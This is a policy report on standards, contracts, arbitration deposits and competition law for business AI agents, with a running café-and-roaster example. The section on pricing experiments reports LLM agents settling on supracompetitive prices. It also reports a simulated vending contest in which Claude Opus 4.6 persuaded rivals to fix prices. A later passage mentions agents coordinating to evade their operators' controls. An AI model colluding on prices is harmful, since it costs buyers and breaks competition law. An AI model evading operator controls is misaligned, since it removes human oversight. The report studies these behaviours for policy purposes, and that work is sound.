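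| Foreign firms | Anyone may comment, but US leadership is a goal | Six US companies signed | The drafters named are Chinese | The drafters named are Chinese, but SAC plans an English version |
| Conduct toward other agents | Identity, permission and logging | No unintended hacking or access | Mutual authentication before any exchange | Not yet public |

NIST took eight months to publish ten principles, while CESI and its partners took somewhat longer to produce seven documents covering everything from registration to tools. These dates do not show that China was simply faster, because NIST was not trying to write a complete protocol. MCP and A2A already existed, and NIST wanted their communities to continue the work.

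Foreign companies could influence the two programmes in different ways. A European developer could answer NIST's questions and propose changes directly to MCP or A2A. In China, SESEC advises European companies to engage early, before guidance becomes a requirement. An industry ministry official told the June meeting that China should align its agent standards with international ones and promote its own abroad. A foreign roaster would still need to know which provider could register its agent and whether it had to set up a Chinese company first.

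### Whether only a state can compel compliance

A roaster can ignore an IETF standard, leave a consortium or turn down a contract, but it must follow the law of any country where it does business. Supporters of state leadership conclude that only a state can make everyone follow a rule, including the companies that would profit most from breaking it. Marketplaces and contracts can also compel compliance, but a state can bind a company without its agreement.

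Even so, a legal penalty works only if someone detects the breach. In the earlier game, breaking a promise was worth 1 more than keeping it. If inspectors catch a share *q* of broken promises and fine each one *F*, the average fine per broken promise is *qF*, so the fine deters only if *F* is more than 1/*q*. A fine just over 2 is enough if inspectors catch half of all breaches, but it must be above 10 if they catch only a tenth. Reliable records can do as much for compliance as harsh penalties, but neither government has yet required agents to keep a record of their agreements.

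Jurisdiction limits what a state can do. If the roaster runs its agent abroad and has no assets in the chain's country, a fine may go unpaid. The chain's government could instead forbid domestic buyers from dealing with unregistered agents. This would work because the roaster wants the sale, but it would impose the rule on foreign companies that had no say in it. If other governments did the same with different rules, agents might split into separate ecosystems.

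Critics also doubt that officials know enough to write rules for agents. Both governments depend heavily on companies for technical knowledge, and the companies can use that dependence to protect their own interests. But some rules require little knowledge of AI. A legislature could make the roaster liable for whatever its agent promises, and let the roaster decide whether to use a better model, a spending check or a human reviewer. Officials need more help from engineers to write technical rules, such as the layout of an identity code, which is a reason to keep those rules separate from the legal duty.

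Surveillance is a more serious objection, especially to compulsory registration. A registry that records the owner of every agent would help the chain trace a fraud, but it would also help a government identify who runs an agent that collects evidence of corruption. The risk grows if the same authority can see the agents' messages. The Chinese architecture includes a service that routes messages between agents, and the ministry does not explain who can read them or how long the operators keep records. NIST's tenets also make agents traceable but do not establish a central registry. A safer law could require registration only for agents that enter into contracts, keep registries separate from message services, and require a court order before a registry reveals an owner. These limits would protect people only where courts will enforce them against the government.

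Finally, a new government may abandon its predecessor's rules. President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, and President Trump obtained different ones in 2026. The Trump administration also renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI and shifted its emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. Policy may change again after the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, delivers its report on AI's risks and opportunities, due around the start of February 2027. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but companies there still have to guess which guidance documents the authorities will make mandatory.

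Legislation would give American companies more certainty than an accord that depends on the president's support. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. These duties mostly concern how a developer runs itself. To protect the café chain, Congress would also have to decide when a company is responsible for an agreement its agent has made.

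## Binding commitments between firms in finance

Banks that compete for the same customers also owe one another large sums, often across borders. They manage the risk with standard private contracts that most of the industry signs. These contracts govern conduct, including what a firm must pay after a default and when it must refrain from exercising a right. Developers and the businesses that run their agents could copy much of this system, though it has always needed help from courts and regulators.

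### One contract for every trade

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of coffee. Firms that trade derivatives directly with each other usually do so under the Master Agreement of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body founded in 1985. They sign the standard text once, put their own changes in a schedule, and add a confirmation for each trade. HMRC's *Understanding corporate finance* explains that all the trades then generally form a single contract, so a firm that defaults on one defaults on all. Each side is obliged to perform only if the other is not in default, a condition that Motani (2021) counts among the agreement's three pillars.

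The single contract matters most when a firm fails. *The Importance of Close-Out Netting* (Mengle, 2010) gives the example of a bank that has two trades with a firm that has just defaulted. The bank owes $1 million on one, and the firm owes $800,000 on the other. Under close-out netting, the bank terminates both trades, values each at what it would cost to replace, and pays the firm's administrator the $200,000 difference. Without netting, the bank would have to pay the whole $1 million at once and might wait years for part of its $800,000. If creditors eventually received 40 cents on the dollar, the bank would recover $320,000, so its net payment would be $680,000 instead of $200,000.

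At the end of 2025, netting reduced firms' exposure to one another in the over-the-counter derivatives market from $22.8 trillion to $3.4 trillion, according to ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026).

The contract could not have achieved this alone, because bankruptcy law in many countries freezes creditors' claims or lets an administrator keep the profitable trades and reject the rest. ISDA therefore wrote a model law and promoted it to governments. Mengle counted 37 jurisdictions with netting laws by early 2010. Saudi Arabia's central bank issued rules based on the model in February 2025, and ISDA (2025) reported that every G20 jurisdiction now recognised netting. It took 40 years from ISDA's founding to reach that point, but the United States and China now both accept the mechanism, even though they are developing separate standards for agents.

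Netting also hurts the failed firm's other creditors, who never signed the Master Agreement. In the example, they lose the $480,000 that the bank saves. Mengle, who was ISDA's head of research, mentions critics who object to this shift of risk, but replies that losing netting could leave banks more than $500 billion short of capital. Legislatures had to choose between these interests because the two firms could not settle by agreement what they owed to everyone else.

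### Giving up a right by joining a protocol

When a large bank is failing, each of its trading partners wants to terminate its contracts with the bank before the others do. A rush to terminate can prevent an orderly rescue and leave them all worse off. Some national laws let regulators briefly pause terminations, but a foreign court might not apply the pause to a contract governed by its own law.

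ISDA wrote a protocol to close this gap, working with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities. Eighteen major banks had signed it by 12 November 2014, according to ISDA (2014). They agreed to respect certain pauses imposed under other countries' laws. They also accepted limits on terminating trades with a healthy company just because a related US company had gone bankrupt. These limits would apply once US regulators issued the necessary rules. The banks kept the right to terminate if their trading partner was itself in insolvency proceedings.

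A bank that joins amends its agreements with every other member at once. Eighteen banks make 153 pairs, so 18 signatures can replace 153 negotiations. Firms that stay out are unaffected, even if they trade with members (Mayer Brown, 2014). A year later, 21 banks signed a revised version that also covered securities lending and similar contracts. The FSB (2015) welcomed the revision.

Joining was voluntary, but regulators had already promised rules to encourage it. Investment funds still hesitated. According to JD Supra's *Orderly Unwinding*, they had to consider their duties to investors before giving up a valuable right. The Federal Reserve (2017) then adopted a rule for the largest banks, phased in from January 2019. According to National Law Review's *Federal Reserve Restricts Termination of Qualified Financial Contracts*, the rule barred these banks from entering into qualified financial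 contracts with anyone who would not accept a 48-hour pause on termination. A fund could still refuse, but it would lose access to the banks it most needed. Banks could comply by using ISDA's protocol, so the regulator did not have to write its own contract.

Developers who wanted agents to give up an advantage could divide the work in the same way. The industry would write the text and let firms join with one signature. A regulator or large public buyer would then require its suppliers to deal only with members. Even with 18 willing banks at the start, getting from the first announcement to a binding rule took more than four years.

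### Judges with a stake in the answer

A credit default swap pays out if a named borrower defaults. It can be unclear whether a missed payment or a change in a debt's terms counts as a default, so someone has to decide. Since 2009, regional panels called Determinations Committees have done this for most of the market. Under ISDA's design, up to ten dealers and five investment firms could vote on each committee. A committee needs an 80% majority to find that a default has occurred, and outside experts can review questions the members fail to settle.

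The members also trade the contracts they rule on. In March 2012, the European committee unanimously found that Greece's debt restructuring had not triggered payment. Eight days later, after Greece had forced reluctant bondholders to take part, the committee unanimously found that payment was due. The facts had changed, but a firm that had bought protection could still reasonably wonder whether the voters stood to gain from waiting. The large majority required and the mix of firms make it harder for one bank to swing a decision, but they help less when most members would profit from the same answer.

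A panel of AI developers would have a similar conflict if it had to decide whether a seller's agent had made a binding promise, because its members sell agents to sellers. It could require members with a stake in a case to step aside, and include buyers and independent arbitrators. A common panel has the advantage of giving the same answer for thousands of contracts, whereas courts in different countries might read identical words differently.

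### Margin, default funds and chargebacks

Many derivatives pass through a clearing house, which becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. Each member deposits collateral, called initial margin, and pays in more as prices move against it. Members also contribute to a shared default fund. If a member fails, the clearing house covers the losses first with that member's margin and contribution, then usually with some of its own capital, and then with the other members' contributions. Clearing houses required $423.5 billion of initial margin for interest-rate and credit default swaps at the end of 2025, according to ISDA.

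The shared fund gives each member a reason to want strict rules for the others. It also makes members pay for one another's defaults. In 2018, a Norwegian electricity trader defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm, and the losses used up about two thirds of the fund.

Card networks do something similar for firms too small to negotiate with one another. If the café chain pays by card and the coffee never arrives, the chain can complain to its bank, which can reverse the payment through the network (a chargeback). The roaster's bank can contest the chargeback with proof of delivery, and the network can rule on the dispute if the banks don't settle it. If the roaster has disappeared, its bank generally bears the loss, so banks check new merchants and may hold back some of their takings. A merchant with too many disputes may face fees or lose the right to accept cards. Banks also share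 lists of merchants they have dropped, which makes it harder for those merchants to start again with another bank.

### What kept diamond traders honest

Private enforcement can work with much less formal structure if a broken promise ruins a trader's reputation. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the New York Diamond Dealers Club, whose 2,000 members often sold stones on credit after a handshake. Applicants needed two years in the trade, and the club posted their pictures for ten days so that members could object. New members spent two years on probation and had to bring disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators instead of a court.

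Members filed about 150 disputes a year, and most ended in a settlement. The arbitrators had to decide within ten days of a hearing, whereas a New York court could take up to three years. The matter stayed secret unless the loser failed to pay promptly. In that case, the club posted the loser's picture along with the judgment and told the other diamond exchanges in its world federation, which had 20 members. The club could also suspend or expel the dealer.

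Bernstein found that dealers kept their agreements more from fear of a damaged reputation than because of the arbitrators. Reputation mattered because dealers expected to trade with each other again, news of a default spread easily, and a dealer without a good name had trouble getting stones or credit. She concluded that private rules displace the law only where following them serves the traders' interests. Courts still supported the system, since they upheld the agreement to arbitrate and could confirm an award.

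These conditions can weaken. Richman, in *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation*, describes how competition from lower-paid workers in India and direct sales by De Beers, the largest diamond supplier, put pressure on the older network of merchants. Agents lack the merchants' social ties from the start. Software can spread news of a default faster than gossip, but the news has to be about the roaster and its owners, because an agent's name is easy to change. The club dealt with a similar problem by holding members personally liable for judgments, along with the companies they traded for.

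Diamond traders and financial firms rely on much the same parts, which an agreement between the café chain and the roaster could adapt.

| Part | In finance | In the diamond club | For the coffee agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard text | ISDA Master Agreement | Bylaws and trade rules | A contract that defines units, dates and binding promises |
| Way to join | Signing a protocol | Admission and probation | One signature by each firm that runs an agent |
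| Adjudicator | Determinations Committee or card network | Elected arbitrators | An arbitrator whom both firms accept |
| Collateral | Margin and default funds | Mainly reputation | A deposit held by a third party |
| Expulsion | Loss of clearing or card services | Suspension and public notice | A ban on the firm under any agent's name |
| Courts | Laws that uphold netting | Confirmation of awards | Ordinary contract and arbitration law |

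### How large a deposit would have to be

The earlier game of promises between the chain and the roaster gives a rough idea of how much collateral agents would need. Each firm got 3 if both kept their promises and 1 if both broke them. If only one broke its promise, it got 4 and the other got 0. Breaking a promise therefore always earned a firm 1 more than keeping it.

Suppose each firm lodges a deposit *D* with a neutral party. An arbitrator detects a real breach with probability *p* and takes the deposit. The arbitrator also makes mistakes, and takes the deposit of a firm that kept its promise with probability *f*. If the other side keeps its promise, the roaster can expect:

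- 3 − *fD* from keeping its own promise
- 4 − *pD* from breaking it

A firm does better by keeping its promise when (*p* − *f*)*D* is greater than 1. The condition is the same if the other side breaks its promise, because that lowers the payoffs from keeping and breaking by 3 each. If the arbitrator catches half of breaches (*p* = 0.5) and wrongly takes the deposits of a tenth of honest firms (*f* = 0.1), the deposit must be more than 2.5. If it catches only a fifth of breaches, with *f* unchanged, the deposit must be more than 10. No deposit is large enough if honest firms lose theirs as often as dishonest ones.

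A bigger deposit also increases the risk to honest firms. With a deposit of 2.5, false findings cost an honest roaster an average of 0.25 per deal, which it can easily afford out of a gain of 3. With a deposit of 20, they cost it an average of 2, and it does no better than in a market where everyone cheats and nobody pays a deposit. Better evidence is therefore worth more than extra collateral, because it makes a smaller deposit sufficient and protects honest firms.

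The rules also have to specify who receives a forfeited deposit. If it all goes to the other firm, that firm has a reason to invent a breach. Arbitrators in the diamond trade sometimes ordered a wrongdoer to give money to charity as well as compensate the victim. In one case, a dealer who had wrongly accused another of theft had to apologise publicly and donate $50,000. An agent contract could likewise use the deposit to cover the victim's actual loss, send the rest elsewhere, and penalise false claims.

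Courts may also limit the deposit. Bernstein notes that US law treats a clause setting unreasonably large damages as a penalty and voids it. In the game, the honest side loses 3 when the other side breaks its promise, so a deposit slightly above 2.5 looks like a fair estimate of the harm. If detection is poor, the deposit would have to be above 10, which looks much more like a penalty.

Unlike a diamond dealer, a software agent could make a thousand promises in an afternoon. If one deposit of 2.5 backed them all, the agent could gain 1,000 by breaking every promise and would lose at most the deposit. The deposit would have to grow with the promises outstanding, as margin does at a clearing house. A single contract on ISDA's model would also give the roaster more to lose, because the chain could end all its open deals with the roaster after one serious breach.

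### What a signed payment mandate proves

Payment companies have started work on the evidence that such a system would need. On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance took up two proposals for purchases by agents: Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google. It assigned both to a payments group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa (FIDO Alliance, 2026). A separate group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how people delegate authority to agents. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* reports that Google is also handing over ownership of AP2. The payments group still has to review both proposals, so the final specifications may differ.

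In AP2, a mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorised. Suppose the café chain's manager signs one for up to 18 bags of coffee at no more than $300 each. The signature shows that someone with the manager's key approved those terms and that nobody has altered them since. If the agent buys 20 bags, anyone who compares the order with the mandate can see that the agent exceeded the limit. If it buys 18 bags at $290 each, the chain will find it hard to deny later that it authorised the purchase.

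The mandate doesn't show that the manager understood the terms, that nobody had stolen the key, or that $290 was a good price. The roaster has to check the mandate's current status to know whether the manager has withdrawn it. Above all, the mandate contains no evidence about the roaster's stock. It could help the roaster defeat a chargeback for an unauthorised payment, but not one for coffee that never arrived. The roaster's agent could also sign its offer, which would prove that it had promised 18 bags but not that the roaster had them.

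Diamond traders used a paper record for a similar purpose. A broker might hear an offer of $500 a carat, report $400 to the seller and keep the difference. Reputation gave the seller little protection because this cheating was so hard to detect. The buyer therefore wrote the offer on an envelope containing the stone and signed across the seal, so the seller could check the offer instead of relying on the broker's honesty. Mandates can provide a similar record for checking some promises by agents, such as staying within a budget or reporting an offer accurately.

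### Harms that a deposit cannot cover

Other promises are hard to enforce because breaking them leaves too little evidence. If the roaster's agent invents a rival buyer to push up the price, the arbitrator may never learn whether that buyer existed. The arbitrator could end up penalizing lying agents barely more often than honest ones, so the deposit needed to deter lying would be enormous. A signed record of every competing offer would help, but honest roasters might not want to reveal their customers' bids.

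Money is also a poor remedy for some harms. If an agent leaked a job applicant's medical history, no deposit could restore her privacy. Even in the diamond trade, arbitrators were not much better than courts at valuing lost business, so they relied on quick decisions to keep the losses small.

A deposit protects only the people who are promised something in the contract. If the agents of two roasters promise each other to keep prices high, a deposit that is forfeited for breaking the promise makes it more reliable, but the cafés that pay the higher prices have no claim on the money. Any private system for enforcing agents' agreements would therefore have to refuse some of them.

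Finally, a small roaster may be unable to put up a deposit, while a dishonest one may put its agent in a company with no other assets. The diamond club let out-of-town dealers into its trading hall only if a member accepted full financial responsibility for them. In return, the member could collect a 1% commission on their deals. Clearing houses likewise make members responsible for their clients, and card networks make banks responsible for the merchants they serve. A marketplace, insurer or AI developer could sponsor the roaster's agent in the same way, and would then have a reason to check the roaster's record and limit how much its agent could promise. But a sponsor could turn away an honest newcomer, and the refusal could raise an antitrust problem if the sponsors competed with the roaster.

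## What competition law allows rival developers to agree

A standard that rival developers write together is an agreement between competitors. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all promise that their agents will record orders in the same way, none of them can win the café chain's business by offering a better record. Competition law normally allows such a standard because this loss of competition is small and buyers benefit a lot from agents that understand one another. The law is much stricter about agreements on prices, output or whom to serve, and some rules for agents' conduct resemble those agreements.

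### Standards under US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing between rivals, as illegal per se, which means they condemn the agreement without considering its justification. They judge most others, usually including agreements on standards, under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

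Courts may not accept safety as a benefit that justifies an agreement between competitors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a Supreme Court case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Developers would therefore do better to argue that a standard helps agents trade than that it protects people from competition.

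A reasonable standard can also lead to liability if someone abuses the process. *Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. An executive of the leading maker was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted an engineering society's boiler code. He helped draft a question to the society, and the committee's chairman wrote a reply that cast doubt on a competitor's device. The leading maker's salespeople used the reply to discourage customers from buying it. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had not approved the scheme, because the two men acted with its apparent authority. A body that publishes a standard for agents would have to monitor who interprets it as well as who writes it.

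In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the association that published a widely used electrical code and vote to keep plastic pipe out of it. The proposal to allow plastic pipe lost 394 to 390 at the association's annual meeting. The steel makers claimed the legal protection that covers petitions to government, since many governments turned the code into law. The Supreme Court rejected this claim because the association was a private body and its voters had money at stake. The steel makers had not broken the association's rules, so developers who follow a consortium's procedures may still break competition law.

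The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 reduced the antitrust risk for standards organisations. Courts must apply the rule of reason to their standards work, and an organisation that notifies the authorities in time owes only actual damages, instead of triple, if it loses. To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process. The Act does not extend this protection to the companies that take part, so Google could owe triple damages over a standard while the organisation that published it owed only actual damages. The Frontier Model Forum, with its six members, would probably not qualify. MCP might not either, because its lead maintainers have a veto and it has no appeals process.

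### The European conditions

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. A restrictive agreement can still be lawful if it improves efficiency, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors describe standards that normally do not restrict competition in the first place. They meet four conditions:

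- Participation is unrestricted.
- The procedure for adopting the standard is transparent.
- Nobody has an obligation to comply.
- Everyone can get access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A message format can meet all of these conditions. A binding commitment fails the third because it obliges developers to comply. It is also hard to reconcile with the fourth. That condition is mainly about patents and the text of the standard, but a developer gains little from reading the text if other agents refuse to deal with its own. A system that requires deposits and expels agents that cheat has to keep some agents out, and its members would need to show that they exclude agents for breaking promises and not for undercutting the members' prices.

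A standard that fails to meet a condition is not automatically illegal, but its members have to defend its effects. They could cite a 1999 decision in which the Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. That agreement was binding and covered most of the market, but buyers would save on electricity and pollution would fall. Agent developers would have to show comparable savings from honest dealing and explain why a voluntary standard could not achieve them.

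An agreement not to do better than the standard is much harder to defend. The Commission fined car makers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to make them cleaner than the law required, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. A standard for agents should therefore set a minimum and leave developers free to compete above it.

### Two sellers whose agents cooperate

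Cooperation between agents can itself be collusion, which is another reason for caution under competition law. Suppose two roasters sell the same coffee, and each bag costs them 4 to supply. Their agents can compete and charge 6, or cooperate and charge 9. Each increase of 1 in the price reduces sales by ten bags.

| | Price 6 | Price 9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags sold | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Sellers' joint profit | 200 | 350 | +150 |
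| Buyers' surplus | 500 | 245 | −255 |
| Total | 700 | 595 | −105 |

Buyers' surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they do pay. Buyers lose 210 of it by paying 3 more for each of the 70 bags still sold. They lose another 45 on the 30 bags they no longer buy, which were worth an average of 1.5 more to them than the old price. Their total loss of 255 exceeds the sellers' gain of 150, so the agents' cooperation leaves society 105 worse off. A test that scored the two agents on their joint profit would still rate them as better cooperators when the price is 9.

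The roasters do not need a contract to keep the price at 9. Sharing the market at that price earns each of them 175 a round. A roaster that charges slightly less takes almost the whole 350 once, but if its rival then goes back to 6 for good, each earns only 100 in every later round. If *d* is the probability that another round follows, staying at 9 is worth 175/(1 − *d*), and undercutting is worth about 350 + 100*d*/(1 − *d*). Staying pays when *d* is at least 0.7. For agents that adjust their prices every hour against the same rival, *d* will easily exceed 0.7.

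### What pricing agents have done in experiments

Software can learn this pattern without being programmed to. Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher price. The programs needed a very long training period, which made some economists doubt that real firms had much to worry about.

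Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 agents a record of past prices and sales and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not send each other messages. They charged less when the prompt reminded them that a lower price usually sells more, but their prices stayed above the competitive level. A roaster could therefore push prices up with instructions that look harmless to a lawyer.

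Agents that can talk to each other may go further than the GPT-4 agents, which only watched each other's prices. In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, described a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses. Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, engaged in open price-fixing by persuading its competitors to charge common prices. Both results come from artificial markets with few sellers, and neither shows how often a business agent would behave this way if its prompt forbade it.

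Some evidence comes from a real market, though it concerns an older kind of software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted one. The researchers could not observe the programs at work, so they inferred adoption from changes in how the stations set prices.

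US law is hard to apply to agents that raise prices just by watching each other, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. European authorities can act on a "concerted practice" or an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement, but they still need more evidence than similar prices. A standard for agents could provide the missing proof. If it required agents to avoid "destructive" price cuts, every developer that signed it would have agreed to restrain prices.

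### Recent cases on pricing software

Courts have so far focused on whether software combines competitors' confidential data. In November 2025, the US Justice Department settled with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. On 29 July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a claim against casino hotels that had fed confidential pricing data into shared software. The court found a conspiracy plausible but did not decide whether one existed. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) compares this ruling with another appeals court's from within the previous year and concludes that claims survive if the software pools competitors' non-public information and fail if it uses each client's data separately. The firm considers the law unclear for tools that mix a client's own data with data from the wider market.

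Authorities are also looking for cases. Britain's competition authority opened an investigation in February 2026 into hotel chains that may have shared information through a common data provider, and in March a senior Commission official described a "large-scale exercise" on pricing algorithms. In a May speech, a US official warned that "software cannot launder collusion". Mayer Brown treats the speech as a sign that criminal prosecutions are coming, though an indictment would be stronger evidence of that.

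These cases matter for the commitment record that would help the café chain prove what the roaster promised. A single registry of every roaster's orders that all their agents could read would pool the kind of data that worried the court. The chain, the roaster and an arbitrator need to see the record of their deal, but other roasters do not.

### Clauses in order of legal risk

Clauses in a draft standard for agents could carry very different risks under competition law. The ratings below are a general guide, because much depends on the exact wording and on how much of the market the members control.

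| Clause | Risk | What could go wrong | A safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common message format | Low | A large member steers the text to shut out a competitor's product | Open drafting, with freedom to use other formats |
| Honesty | Low | Rivals' agents reveal future prices or costs in the name of candour | Forbid false statements without requiring disclosure to competitors |
| Honouring contracts | Low between buyer and seller | The same duty makes a cartel's promises more reliable | Exclude agreements between competitors on prices, output or customers |
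| Refusing service to non-compliant agents | Moderate to high | Members boycott a cheaper rival | Publish test results and let each firm decide for itself |
| Price restraint | Very high | Members fix prices | None |

An honesty clause must be drafted carefully where it covers bargaining. It could forbid a roaster's agent to invent a rival buyer, since that would protect the chain from a lie. But if it also stopped the chain's agent from asking several roasters for competing offers, it would protect the roasters from competition. Calling that ban an ethical rule would not make it lawful. The engineers' association defended a similar ban on ethical grounds and lost.

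Refusing service is the hardest clause to judge, because a standard may be hard to enforce without any threat of exclusion. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the US Supreme Court declined to treat a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal without evidence that the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors could not do without. A small marketplace could probably expel a roaster whose agent kept breaking promises. Five developers that supply most of the agents in use would face much greater legal risk if they jointly refused service. The Commission's guidelines treat it as a restriction by object when, for example, manufacturers set a standard and then press others not to sell products that depart from it.

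### Safety talks and agreements to slow down

AI companies raised similar questions in 2026 when they began to discuss slowing the development of their most advanced models. US authorities offered little guidance at the time. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

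Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the problem is solved. Companies face little legal risk if each decides for itself whether to pause. A formal agreement could be illegal per se as a restriction of output. An arrangement in which each company signs separately with a common auditor is less risky than a formal agreement but riskier than independent decisions, because one company's failed test would still halt another's work.

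The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. This applies less strongly to behavioural commitments between agents, because a promise not to deceive customers does not reduce output. A court has little reason to condemn such a promise just because it is enforceable.

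The debate became public in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, who objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

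The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a July bill introduced by Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would protect some agreements between companies as well as conversations. It would let companies exchange information and assistance about listed security risks, such as theft by hostile states, help with weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first told the Justice Department which risk they had in mind and what they planned to restrict. They would not need approval.

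Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed risk. The government could still seek an injunction if their agreement was likely to make the risks worse overall. But the bill's explicit warning that it does not permit price-fixing or boycotts applies only to the part on information sharing, not to agreements on a delay. The public also could not see the notices from companies that agreed on a delay, so there is more room for abuse than the word "narrow" suggests.

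The bill would do little for most cooperation standards. Developers could use it to share evidence that agents were coordinating to evade their operators' controls, because loss of oversight is a listed risk, but it would not cover a rule against bluffing about coffee.

It is unclear how far the proposal has advanced. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an effort to attach it to the annual defence bill, while Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relayed a Bloomberg report that it had already been attached. The Senate had not begun debating its defence bill by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

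### Whether the fears are exaggerated

Many antitrust specialists think companies already have enough freedom to cooperate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites his view alongside a 2014 policy statement in which US authorities said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and did not need a waiver to do so.

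The companies' behaviour gives this view some support. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, offered to meet any leading laboratory with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that none had asked for a meeting by 17 September. If legal uncertainty had been the main obstacle, a meeting would have been an easy first step. By October, however, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

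Specialists also disagree about the slowdown itself. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. In his view, the law already protects them under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows limits on competition that a legitimate collaboration needs. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies weakened their case by talking about slowing down. He says they could have emphasised joint safety procedures and presented later releases as a consequence. His advice is sensible, but a court would consider what the companies agreed as well as how they described it.

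The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the authorities would help. One panellist said industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not name the panellists or give exact numbers, so the paper is more useful as a collection of arguments than as a survey.

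Guidance does not bind state governments or private plaintiffs, who can claim triple damages. Felstead takes the fear seriously mainly because even a company that expects to win may prefer to avoid years of litigation. The fear is most reasonable for agreements on the pace of development. It looks exaggerated for a shared message format or a rule against false statements to customers, where it could serve as an excuse for doing nothing.

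Developers could test this at modest cost by requesting a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched these letters in July 2026. A consortium could submit a draft containing the format, the commitment record and the honesty rule, and ask separately about refusing service. The department could later withdraw its letter, as it did with one from 1987 less than a month after the relaunch (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). The consortium would also need separate advice for Europe, where a US letter has no legal force.

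## Capture by dominant firms

A company can capture a standards body without breaking its rules, as the steel-pipe makers showed in *Allied Tube*. Large AI developers have similar opportunities in the bodies that write agent standards. They also know a great deal about agents, so it is hard to tell capture from useful help.

Scholars define capture in wider and narrower ways. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), counts as capture any process through which special interests affect state intervention. *Brainrot* (2026) reserves the term for regulation that moves away from the public interest and toward the interests of specific groups. The narrower definition suits standards better, because under the wider one every helpful comment from a developer would count as capture. Capture doesn't require corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier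 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out.

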